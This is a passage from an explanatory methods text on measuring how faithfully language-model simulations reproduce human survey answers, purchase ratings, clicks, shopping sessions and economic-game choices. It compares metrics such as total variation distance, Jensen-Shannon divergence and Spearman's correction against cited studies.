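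The highest possible exact-match score is the average probability of each person's most likely answer, and two rounds of answers are not enough to determine it. On the study's 52 two-option questions, participants repeated 88.4% of their answers. If every answer were equally likely to change and the two rounds were independent, the best possible predictor would be right about 94% of the time. If some answers were completely fixed and the rest were coin flips, the best possible score would be 88.4%, the same as the retest. The combined simulation scored 83.8%, so it could improve in either case, but it is unclear by how much.

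Normalised accuracy is sometimes above 1. In the GPT-4o results, it was 1.05 for the question of whether a participant's mother had worked while they were growing up. The interview also included this question, so the model could usually look up the answer.

Memory has the opposite effect, because people who remember what they said two weeks earlier will seem more consistent than their opinions really are. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their questions with reliability estimates that Hout and Hastings had made from surveys two years apart, using a method that separates random error from real change. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the older estimates. Park and colleagues suggest that memory or the online format may explain the difference, and conclude that their retest is a demanding standard.

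### Simulations that repeat themselves

Simulations can be much more consistent than people. Park and colleagues ran interview-based simulations of 200 participants twice, and the simulations repeated 96% of their survey answers, compared with 80% for the participants. On individual personality questions, the figures were 92% and 58%. This is close to always predicting a person's most likely answer, which helps exact-match accuracy but makes the simulated person's answers vary less than the real person's.

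How consistently a simulation repeats its own answers depends on the model. When the researchers reran GPT-4o interview simulations for 100 people, the simulations repeated only 79% of their answers, slightly less than the 81% for the people themselves. GPT-4o was less accurate on the same survey, so this result does not make it the better simulation.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares the repeat reliability of many models with a human figure of 0.78, pooled from published studies. This comparison helps spot models whose answers are too random or too fixed, but a model can match the human figure while giving answers that no human sample would give.

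Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr found this pattern in market research. They repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, according to *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). They collected three human samples and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables. They examined whether the results of a whole sample would recur, which is a different kind of consistency from one person's retest.

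Generating all the respondents with a single prompt gave an average consistency pass rate of 0.59, and generating them one after another raised it to 0.75. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for human samples. Yet average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. A company that reran its simulated survey and got consistent results would therefore have learned very little about its customers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which combines eleven tests of synthetic surveys, also found that simulated respondents can answer consistently and still fail seriously in other ways.

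### Spearman's correction

For correlations there is an older way to allow for noise, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced. Random error in either set of answers weakens the correlation between them. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of people's answers × reliability of simulated answers)

Reliability here means the correlation between two rounds of answers from the same source. In the ten-person example, the first answers and the retest correlate at 0.90, so the participants' reliability is 0.90. If the twins would repeat their answers exactly, their reliability is 1. Correcting for reliability then raises the correlation between the twins and the participants from 0.80 to 0.80 / √0.90 = 0.84.

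On survey questions with ordered options, the combined simulation of Park and colleagues has a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers. (This is an estimate for the continuous opinions that presumably lie behind the options, so it doesn't suffer from the coarseness of the scale.) People's retest correlation is 0.76 and the simulation's is about 0.98, which gives

0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74

Nearly all of the correction comes from the human side. For yes/no questions, the correlation rises from 0.76 to 0.82.

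With a reliability of 0.76, a simulation that predicted everyone's stable opinion exactly would correlate at √0.76 = 0.87 with a single round of answers. Normalised correlation divides by the retest correlation rather than its square root, so it treats 0.76 as the maximum and would turn a correlation of 0.64 into 0.84.

The corrected figure describes how well a simulation tracks the stable part of people's opinions, not how well it predicts what they will tick on a form. The correction assumes that the errors are random and unrelated, which may not hold when the prompt contains other answers from the same sitting. The combined simulation's accuracy falls from 72.8% to 70.7% when the researchers score it against the second round of answers, while the demographic simulation's hardly changes. Part of what the model picks up from survey answers may therefore be the person's mood that day or how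 they were using the scale.

### Purchase intent and a simulated retest

A well-known result from market research also uses a human ceiling. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, report in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* that simulated consumers reach 90% of human test–retest reliability. In the 57 surveys of personal care products they used, 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product. Each person rated one product, and nobody answered twice.

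The researchers imitated a retest by randomly splitting each survey's participants in half. They calculated each product's average rating in each half, then correlated the two sets of averages across the 57 products. They repeated this 2,000 times and averaged the correlations. "Correlation attainment" is the simulation's average correlation with one human half, divided by this average human correlation. It measures whether the simulation ranks products as people do, not whether it predicts any individual's rating.

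Some adjustment is reasonable because the products' average ratings were all close to 4, so chance differences between participants could easily change the products' order. But the formula divides by the human correlation without taking its square root. The unadjusted correlation behind the 90% is 0.72, which implies a human correlation of roughly 0.8. A simulation that reproduced each product's true average would then have a correlation of about √0.8 = 0.89 with the averages from one half of the participants, for an attainment of about 112%. The reported 90% is about 80% of that maximum.

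Noisier human data also make a simulation look better. Suppose its ratings correlate at 0.8 with the true averages. If the two human halves also correlate at 0.8, its attainment is 89%. If smaller surveys reduced the human correlation to 0.5, the same simulation's attainment would be 113%.

The study's main contribution is a way of getting ratings from the model. When asked directly for a number, GPT-4o nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. In the study's method, the model instead writes a short statement about whether it would buy the product. A second program compares the statement's meaning with that of five reference statements, one for each rating, and converts the similarities into probabilities. This raised attainment from about 82% to 90%, and the similarity between simulated and real distributions from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

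Maier and colleagues wrote the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on other surveys. They also compared it with a conventional machine-learning model, which reached 65%. That model's inputs included each product's category, price tier and source but not its description, so it is a fairly weak baseline for a language model that had the description.

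Attainment and distributional similarity can move in opposite directions. When the researchers removed the demographic information from Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt, distributional similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but attainment fell from 91% to 16%, or to 50% with the most favourable set of reference statements. The simulated consumers gave high ratings about as often as real ones did, but not to the same products.

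## Comparing distributions of answers

Pollsters and market researchers mostly want to know how many people hold a view, and it matters little to them who gave which answer. For this purpose a simulation has to match the distribution of answers, meaning the share of people who choose each option. In the ten-person example, the shares are:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
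| Simulation | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average answer is 3.2 for the people and 3.3 for the simulation. But anyone who relied on the simulation would conclude that nobody feels strongly about the statement, when three of the ten people chose an extreme answer.

### Error per option and total variation distance

The average error per option is the mean of the gaps in the last row, here 80 / 5 = 16 percentage points. Polling firms like this measure because it uses the same units as the poll. But it depends on how many options a question has. If the question had offered five more options that no person or twin chose, the average error would fall from 16 to 8 points, even though every answer would be the same.

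Total variation distance (TVD) avoids this by adding up the gaps and halving the sum:

TVD = ½ × Σ |share of people − share of simulation|

In the example, TVD is 0.8 / 2 = 0.40, so 40% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to reproduce the human distribution. TVD runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common. An average error of 16 points corresponds to a TVD of 0.40 on a five-option question but only 0.16 on a yes/no question, so average errors are hard to compare across questionnaires.

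### Earth mover's distance

TVD and the error per option both ignore the order of the options. If a simulation is right about everyone except the two people who answered 5, the TVD is 0.20 whether it gives them a 4 or a 1. Giving them a 1 is the worse mistake, because it turns strong supporters into strong opponents.

Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, is the average number of scale steps by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.2 steps for the first mistake and 0.8 for the second. On a rating scale, researchers can calculate it from cumulative shares, the shares of answers at or below each point:

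earth mover's distance = Σ |cumulative share of people − cumulative share of simulation|

| Answers up to and including | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Simulation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.5 steps, or a normalised distance of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

This measure only makes sense if the options have an order, so it does not suit a question that asks for someone's religion. It also treats all steps between neighboring options as equal, though moving from "disagree" to "neutral" may be a bigger change than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". An answer such as "don't know" has no place on the scale, so researchers have to leave it out or compare it separately.

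### Options that no simulated person chooses

Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory. It measures how much more surprising the real answers are to someone who expects the simulated shares than to someone who knows the real ones:

KL(people to simulation) = Σ share of people × log₂(share of people / share of simulation)

The result is in bits. If some participants choose an option that no simulated person chooses, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens in the example because no twin answers 1 or 5.

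An infinite penalty can be useful, since a simulation that gives zero probability to an opinion real people hold has a serious fault. But simulated people may also miss an option by chance. If each of ten simulated people has a 10% probability of choosing an option, there is a 35% chance that none of them will. This is less of a problem when the model gives a probability for every option.

Many researchers avoid infinite values by adding a small amount to each share, but the result depends heavily on the amount. Adding 0.01 to the two empty options in the example, and rescaling so that the shares sum to 1, gives a divergence of 1.0 bits. Adding 0.001 gives 2.0 bits. The result also depends on the direction of measurement. The divergence from the simulation to the people is only 0.67 bits, because the formula then weights each option by its simulated share and the empty options contribute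 nothing. A published figure is hard to interpret unless the paper states both the direction and the amount added.

Jensen–Shannon divergence solves the problem of empty options by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. In the example, the midpoint shares are 5%, 15%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The measure is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from this midpoint, here 0.20 bits. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. Some papers report its square root, here 0.45, under a similar name.

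| Measure | Uses the order of options | Effect of an option with no simulated answers | Ten-person example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error per option | No | Counts the option's real share as error | 16 points |
| Total variation distance | No | Counts the option's real share as error | 0.40 |
| Earth mover's distance | Yes | Depends on how far the missing answers have to move | 0.5 steps |
| Kullback–Leibler, people to simulation | No | Infinite if any real person chose it | Infinite |
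| Jensen–Shannon | No | Stays finite | 0.20 bits |

### The right shares from the wrong people

None of these measures changes if the simulated answers are matched to the wrong people. Reversing the order of the ten twins' answers leaves every figure in the table above the same, but raises the person-level MAE from 0.7 to 1.5.

Earth mover's distance equals the lowest MAE that any assignment of the simulated answers to the people could produce. In the example, the best assignment gives an MAE of 0.5, the actual twins give 0.7, and the reversed order gives the highest possible MAE. A low earth mover's distance therefore makes accurate individual predictions possible, but does not show that the simulation has made any.

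The simple predictors from the person-by-person comparison show how much it matters whether individual answers or distributions are compared. "Random answers" here means an equal share for each answer option, as random answering would produce in the long run.

| Compared with people's first answers | Average error per option | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, shuffled | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
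| Random answers | 4 points | 0.10 | 0.2 steps |
| Same people, retest | 8 points | 0.20 | 0.3 steps |
| Twins | 16 points | 0.40 | 0.5 steps |
| 3 for everyone | 28 points | 0.70 | 1.0 steps |

Shuffled and random answers had the lowest similarity scores when each person counted separately, but here they score higher than the twins. Random answers even score higher than the retest, because the ten people happen to be spread almost evenly over the five options. On a question where 90% of people agree, the same random answers would be far off.

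### SimBench

A benchmark that averages over many questions has to deal with this unevenness, because the same distance can be a good result on one question and a poor one on another. SimBench, the collection of 20 datasets that Hu and colleagues assembled, uses random answering as its zero point. For a single question, the score is

score = 100 × (1 − TVD between people and model / TVD between people and equal shares)

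A model that reproduces the human distribution exactly scores 100. One that does only as well as equal shares scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score, with no lower limit. On the ten-person item, the twins score 100 × (1 − 0.40 / 0.10) = −300, because equal shares are so close to the real answers. If people's answers were exactly even, the formula would divide by zero.

SimBench therefore divides the distance between model and people on each question by the mean distance between people and equal shares across all questions in the same dataset. If the ten-person item belonged to a dataset where that mean was 0.35, the twins would score 100 × (1 − 0.40 / 0.35) = −14. Using the mean prevents a few evenly split questions from dominating the result, but a score for a single question no longer shows whether the model did better than random answering on it. Equal shares would score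 71 on this item, although their average score over the whole dataset is 0.

The benchmark has two parts. In the first, models predict how a dataset's whole population answered 7,167 questions. The second has 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, and deliberately uses questions on which groups differ. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average over both parts, 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5, and most models scored below 20. Ten scored below 0, including a small model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, at −21.4. A negative score means that a model's predictions were less accurate than assuming equal shares for all answers.

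These results are from 2025, and every model in that list now has stronger successors. Within model families, scores rose steadily with size. Across models, scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that later models would do better. But letting models reason for longer before answering did not help. Training models to follow instructions improved predictions where people largely agree but worsened predictions where opinion is divided, which is where a survey is most informative. Models had particular trouble with religious and ideological groups.

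A score of 40.8 means that the best model removed about 41% of the error of random answering. It doesn't show that the model's predictions are closer to equal shares than to the human answers, as Hu and colleagues conclude. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a yes/no question. A model that predicts 58% and one that predicts 82% both score 40, since each is 12 points off and equal shares are 20 points off. The 58% prediction is closer to an even split than to the human answer, but the 82% prediction exaggerates the majority and is much closer to the human answer. These two errors need different remedies, even though they produce the same score.

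SimBench's score is based on TVD, so it also ignores how far apart the answers on a rating scale are. A model that predicts "agree" when participants chose "strongly agree" gets the same score as one that predicts "strongly disagree".

### How far apart two human samples are

A second sample from the same population would not give exactly the same shares as the first. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) puts the margin of sampling error at plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for a June 2026 poll of 3,488 American adults. By the usual convention, this means about 95% of such samples would be within 1.8 points of the figure for the whole population. The margin for a difference between two such polls is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points. For a subgroup of 350 people within one poll, it is about 5.7 points.

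Distances are more awkward than single percentages, because they can never be negative. Chance errors push them upwards, and averaging over hundreds of questions does not cancel this out. If a population has the same distribution as the ten people's first answers, two random samples from it will differ on average by the following amounts:

| People in each sample | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
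| Expected total variation distance | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.035 |

With ten people per sample, chance alone produces a distance almost as large as the twins' 0.40, so the example is far too small to show how well the twins represent a population. For judging how well the twins match these ten people, the more relevant comparison is the distance between the people's own first answers and their retest, which is 0.20.

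A fidelity study should therefore report the distance between two human samples next to the distance between the simulation and the human sample. The simplest way to estimate the human distance is to split the human sample at random many times, as Maier and colleagues did with their purchase ratings, and average the distance between the halves. This sets too easy a standard for the simulation, because each half is smaller than the full sample and both halves are noisy. For a sample of 2,000 people with the distribution above, the halves would differ by about 0.035, while a very large simulation that matched the population perfectly would differ from the full sample by only about 0.017.

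Noise affects small groups most, so Hu and colleagues took their group questions from only the five largest surveys. They also did not combine characteristics to form groups such as women aged 30 to 49, because those groups would have been too small.

Splitting one sample also misses differences caused by how researchers recruit participants. In the American poll, 86% of the panel members Pew invited took part, but the cumulative response rate was 3%, counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. The margin of error does not include any bias this causes. In an earlier test of survey methods, Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to six samples of Americans, three from panels that recruit people at random and three from companies whose participants sign themselves up. If a simulation's results differ from a human sample's by no more than such samples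 differ from one another, the simulation matches that sample about as well as a sample from another supplier would. The plant-based meat survey described in CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break allows a similar comparison with its three human samples, though all three came from one recruitment platform, Prolific.

### Synthetic polls and real polls

Verasight, an American survey firm, has published a series of tests of simulated respondents. It sells access to human panels, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but its reports describe the methods in some detail. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), pollsters and market researchers submitted their own questions, on subjects from the state of democracy to which animals people could defeat in an unarmed fight. Verasight put the questions to 2,000 adults. It then wrote a persona prompt for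 each participant, with demographics, ideology, party and 2024 vote, and had GPT-5.2 answer every question separately.

Across 305 options in 52 single-answer questions, the average error was 14.5 percentage points per option. With almost six options per question, this corresponds to an average TVD of about 0.43. On average, more than four in ten simulated answers would have to move to a different option to match the human distribution, regardless of who gave them. Two human samples of 2,000 would differ by a TVD of roughly 0.03 through chance.

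The error was smallest for politics, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care, at 23.4. Some political questions had very small errors, such as whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, where the average was 2.5 points. On whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, the error was 33 points. Morris and Leff attribute the difference between topics to the personas, because party and past vote predict political opinions much better than they predict someone's experience of doctors. This is plausible, but part of the difference could come from the number of options, since questions with fewer options tend to have larger errors per option.

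Morris and Leff also fitted a line that predicts the simulated shares from the real ones. They took its slope of 0.82 as a sign that the model spreads its answers too evenly, but a slope below 1 does not establish this, because the slope also depends on the correlation between simulated and real shares. It equals that correlation multiplied by the ratio of the simulated shares' standard deviation to the real shares'. If the correlation were 0.6, a slope of 0.82 would mean that the simulated shares vary about 1.4 times as much as the real ones, so the model would be putting too many answers on too few options.

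That second pattern was clear in the questions that allowed several answers. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options. Real people chose four of those 24 more than 30% of the time, and one of those four 40% of the time. Because the shares in such questions do not sum to 100%, the distribution distances above do not apply to the question as a whole, and researchers have to treat each option as a separate yes/no question. Morris and Leff left these questions out of their average error and advise against using language models for them at all.

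Simulated samples can look much more accurate on familiar questions than on new ones. In Verasight's first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris found average errors from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and an average of 8 points within demographic groups. That test covered only two poll questions, which Verasight had put to 1,500 adults in June 2025. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns later tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, but it was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

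Morris and colleagues also increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, but the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. For a share near 50%, this increase should cut the margin of sampling error from 4.4 points to 1.4. Since the total error hardly changed, very little of it can have been due to chance. A large simulated sample gives a precise estimate of the model's answers, but a conventional margin of error calculated from it would be badly misleading about how closely those answers match real people's.

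*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew study, tested whether digital twins given profile information about respondents could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The study also examined topical questions, factual knowledge and the effect of changing the AI model. Pew reached a similar conclusion to Verasight but, unlike Verasight, does not sell human panels to clients.

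A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), identifies two patterns behind the errors: the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions. Near-unanimity can arise even when a model estimates public opinion fairly well, because recording only each twin's most likely answer can turn a 65% probability of agreeing into 100% agreement. If 65% of real participants agree, the TVD is then 0.35, even though the model's probabilities were exactly right.

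Exaggerated group differences are easier to overlook because they can cancel out in the total. Suppose 40% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agree with a statement, while a simulation gives 10% and 90%. With equal numbers in each party, both totals are 50%, so the overall TVD is 0 even though the TVD within each party is 0.30. A good match for the whole population therefore doesn't show that a breakdown by party, age or race is reliable.

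Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls and averages of human polls with preliminary returns. Morris, Leff and Enns drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states and had a GPT-6 model estimate how likely each persona was to vote for either party. They fixed these forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have learned the results in training, and used polling averages from the same day.

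| | Simulated polls | Real polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Errors in a margin are twice as large as errors in a candidate's share, so 8.3 points corresponds to about 4 points on each candidate. That is much better than the 12.1 points for political questions in the January test, but vote choice is closely tied to party. The personas also came from a population model that the researchers had fitted to the 2024 election results, so some of the accuracy may come from that model.

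Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its stronger lean towards Republicans. If each method's average lean were removed, the typical errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points. Fourteen races with largely shared errors are too few to establish a difference of that size. Compared with a separate voter survey, the simulated voters also understated the differences between demographic groups, the opposite of what Pew found. This may be partly because Verasight used each persona's probabilities, which preserve a voter's uncertainty, instead of assigning every voter to one party.

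## Choice similarity: clicks, purchases and decisions in games

If a shopper buys a kettle and the simulation buys a toaster, the difference can't be measured in scale steps. The same is true of most clicks and some moves in economic games. For a single choice of this kind, the simplest individual measure is the same-choice rate, the share of people whose simulation chooses as they did, which is exact match applied to behaviour. The simplest group measure compares the shares of participants and simulations choosing each option, for example by total variation distance (TVD).

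### When individuals and shares disagree

Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. The table compares four simulations of them.

| Simulation | Share choosing A | Same-choice rate | TVD | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent chooses A | 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Agents choose A at random 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| Right shares, some knowledge of individuals | 70% | 68% | 0 | 0.24 |
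| Right shares, worst possible pairing | 70% | 40% | 0 | −0.43 |

The 58% comes from 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3. These random agents reproduce the shares perfectly, but their choices contain no information about individuals. The agents that all choose A match more people, but anyone relying on them would conclude that nobody wants B. The third simulation has real information about individual preferences, yet its same-choice rate is lower than that of the simulation where every agent chooses A.

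If agents choose A with probability q, regardless of whom they represent, their same-choice rate is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1. Individual accuracy can therefore reward uniform behaviour, just as MAE rewards answers that vary too little. Choice shares don't measure individual agreement, so a simulation with perfect shares can match anywhere from 40% to 100% of individuals. Kappa is 0 for both uninformed simulations, so it doesn't show which of them has the right shares. A study of choices needs both an individual measure and a group measure.

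### Choosing several options

Some questions let people tick several options, and shoppers often click on several products. Jaccard similarity and Hamming similarity both compare such sets:

Jaccard = options that both chose / options that at least one chose

Hamming = options on which both made the same decision / all options

Suppose a person picks A and B out of ten options, and the agent picks B and C. Jaccard similarity is 0.33, because they share one of the three options that at least one of them picked. Hamming similarity is 0.80, because they agree on eight of the ten options, including the seven that neither picked.

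| The agent picks | Jaccard | Hamming |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.80 |
| Two options at random (expected value) | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| All ten options | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An agent that picks nothing has the same Hamming similarity as one that picks as many options as the person did and gets half of them right. If the person picked two of twenty options, both agents would score 0.90. Hamming similarity suits lists where leaving an option blank is a real decision, such as a checklist of symptoms. Jaccard similarity is much more informative for products on a shopping site, where people ignore nearly everything.

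Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, used both measures to compare simulated answers with those of six people working in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. They estimated chance agreement by comparing randomly permuted answers, which is a sensible baseline for any set measure. They also ran each simulated expert ten times and had to combine the ten sets into one, and the result can depend on how this is done. For example, if the model picks A and B in four runs, A and C in three, and B and C in three, the most frequent set is A and B. But each option appears in at least six runs, so a majority rule gives A, B and C, a combination the model never produced. Giarimpampa and colleagues used the most frequent set for their main results, in which the simulations matched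 the experts poorly. The experts' selections also varied widely, and six people are too few to represent a profession.

### First clicks on real designs

In a first-click test of a website design, participants see a still image of a page, read a task such as activating a membership, and show where they would click first. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, reran twelve such tests with language models. Various organisations had carried out the tests for their own purposes on the research platform UXtweak, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in total. Nine of the tests used desktop websites, two used mobile apps and one used diagrams.

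The models could not reliably give the coordinates of a click, so the researchers listed the clickable areas in each image and had the models choose from the list. In the main condition, they described the whole sample to GPT-4.1, including the distribution of ages and personality scores, and the model predicted how many participants would click on each area. This method gives the share of participants who would choose each area, but not which area each participant would choose.

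The area chosen most often was the same for simulated and real participants in 71% of tasks. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.48, close to the 0.45 for the twins in the ten-person example. The simulated and real shares differed significantly in 53% of tasks. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a significance test detects smaller differences as samples grow, and a task without a significant difference may still have quite different shares.

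Rank-order agreement, the share of options with the same place in both popularity rankings, averaged only 0.16. This measure is very strict. If people rank four options A, B, C, D and the simulation ranks them B, A, D, C, the score is 0, although Spearman's rank correlation is 0.6. The measure also gives the ninth most popular link as much weight as the first. Still, a random ordering of ten options puts one in the right place on average, which scores 0.10, so 0.16 is not much better than chance.

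The study also measured how widely clicks were spread, using normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ share × log(share) / log(number of options)

It is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 1 if all options are equally popular.

| | Normalised entropy | Different areas clicked per task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.61 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1, whole sample at once | 0.43 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whole sample at once | 0.54 | 6.5 |
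| GPT-4.1, one person at a time | 0.02 | 1.2 |

In most tasks, the overwhelming majority of GPT-4.1's clicks went to a single area whose label was related to the wording of the task, whether or not people clicked there. It overlooked banners that people expected to be clickable, and it clicked the search field when most people used the menu. GPT-5.2 spread its clicks more widely, but the other click measures did not improve significantly.

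The last row is a real case of the uniform simulation from the 70/30 example. When GPT-4.1 was given one participant's profile at a time, nearly all the simulated people clicked on the same area, and the shares differed significantly from the real ones in 96% of tasks. A same-choice rate could easily have hidden this in tasks where most real participants also chose that area. In the main condition, describing the sample in detail also gave no better clicks than leaving the description out.

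Each condition was run once, although pretests with three runs showed little variation. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which has an interest in tests with human participants. Both models now have stronger successors.

### Following a shopper step by step

In a shopping session, every choice changes what the shopper sees next. Researchers can score a simulation of the session in two ways. In a replay, they give the model the real session up to some point, and it predicts the next action. They then give it the person's actual action before it predicts the following one, so one mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. In a rollout, the model chooses every action from start to finish, and researchers compare the finished sessions with real ones.

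Matching a simulated session to a real one action by action would be too harsh. Suppose a person opens the page for one pair of shoes, goes back, opens the page for a second pair and adds it to the cart, while the simulation goes straight to the second pair's page and adds it to the cart. No simulated action matches the real action at the same position, even though both shoppers chose the same shoes.

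Replay scores also depend on what counts as a match. *Customer-R1* requires every component to be right, so for a search the model must predict the action, the search box and the exact words typed. A coarser score in the same paper requires only the right kind of click. This is still more informative than counting every click as the same action, because clicks have different purposes. In *OPeRA*, about 21% of clicks concern reviews and 6% concern purchases.

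The largest comparison with real shopping logs is *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 64,729 sessions by 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform, with 13 types of action. Scrolling down the main product feed makes up 38% of all actions, so a program that always predicted scrolling would be right 38% of the time. *UserArena* therefore leaves scrolling out of its accuracy score and averages over nine other types, giving each equal weight. Always predicting the same action then scores at most 0.11. A predicted click on a product counts as correct only if the model also names the right product.

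The table shows four of the nine simulators tested on single sessions, all built on the same small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-2B. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and simulated session endings: purchase, cart only, browsing only, or cut off at the researchers' limit on actions.

| Simulator | Next-action accuracy (replay) | Error in average session length (rollout) | Error in cart additions per click (rollout) | Divergence of session endings (rollout) |
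|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.32 | 1.7 actions | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| *Customer-R1* method | 0.31 | 2.9 actions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| STA | 0.29 | 1.8 actions | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| SimUSER | 0.17 | 9.3 actions | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The first two simulators predict the next action almost equally well but produce very different complete sessions. Across the dataset, shoppers made about 0.3 additions to the cart per product click, so the second simulator's error of 0.40 is larger than the real rate. SimUSER is little more than half as accurate as the second simulator at predicting the next action, but its sessions end much more like real ones. Even the best simulator misses about two thirds of next actions on this measure. Some of those misses will be reasonable choices that the person didn't make, but it is impossible to tell how many without a human retest.

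OPTD is the researchers' own method, and four of the nine researchers work at Alibaba. During training, a teacher model with access to a summary of the shopper's intentions over the whole session corrects the simulator's own attempts, which may explain why its sessions are more coherent.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the simulators could reproduce the result of an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions. The platform had used the test to compare two ways of ranking products. With 10,000 simulated users, OPTD produced 71% of the real difference in click-through rate, STA 30%, and untrained Qwen3.5-2B less than 1%. Two much larger models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, produced 158% and 215%. In every simulation, the same ranking had the higher click-through rate as in the real test, which would have been enough to choose between the two, though Qwen's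 difference was practically zero. A single test cannot show how often a simulator would correctly predict the better version.

Overlap between products can mislead in a different way. If a person opens two products out of twenty and a simulation opens all twenty, the simulation includes both of the person's choices, but only a tenth of its clicks are right. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, compared simulated and real shoppers on 5,274 sessions from an East Asian marketplace. The table compares a prompted simulator, Agent4Rec, with their own trained model, RecVerse.

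| | Real shoppers | Agent4Rec | RecVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the person's products (F1) | – | 10.7% | 7.2% |
| Click-through rate | 9.1% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Add-to-cart rate | 15.9% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| Conversion rate (purchases) | 13.5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |

F1 here combines precision (the share of products chosen by the simulation that the person also chose) with recall (the share of products chosen by the person that the simulation also chose). Tang and colleagues attribute Agent4Rec's higher overlap to its excessive activity. That explains its recall, but its precision was also higher, 9.4% compared with 7.4%, and indiscriminate clicking would not normally raise precision, so part of its advantage may be real. RecVerse's browsing is much closer to a person's, but its conversion rate is only about a third of the real rate.

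Completing a purchase is even weaker evidence of similarity. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and decided to put something in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, but their product choices differed from those of human shoppers. They also explored more systematically and rarely reported the frustration that people did.

### Giving and trusting for money

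Besides the dictator game, participants in Park and colleagues' study played three other games for money. In the trust game, the first player sends money, the researchers triple it, and the second player decides how much to return. Each participant played both roles. In the public goods game, each dollar a player contributes benefits the group but returns only fifty cents to the contributor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Including the dictator game, each participant made five decisions.

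The table gives three scores for the same choices, with MAE on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | MAE | Correlation within a person, across games | Correlation across people, within a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic simulation | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
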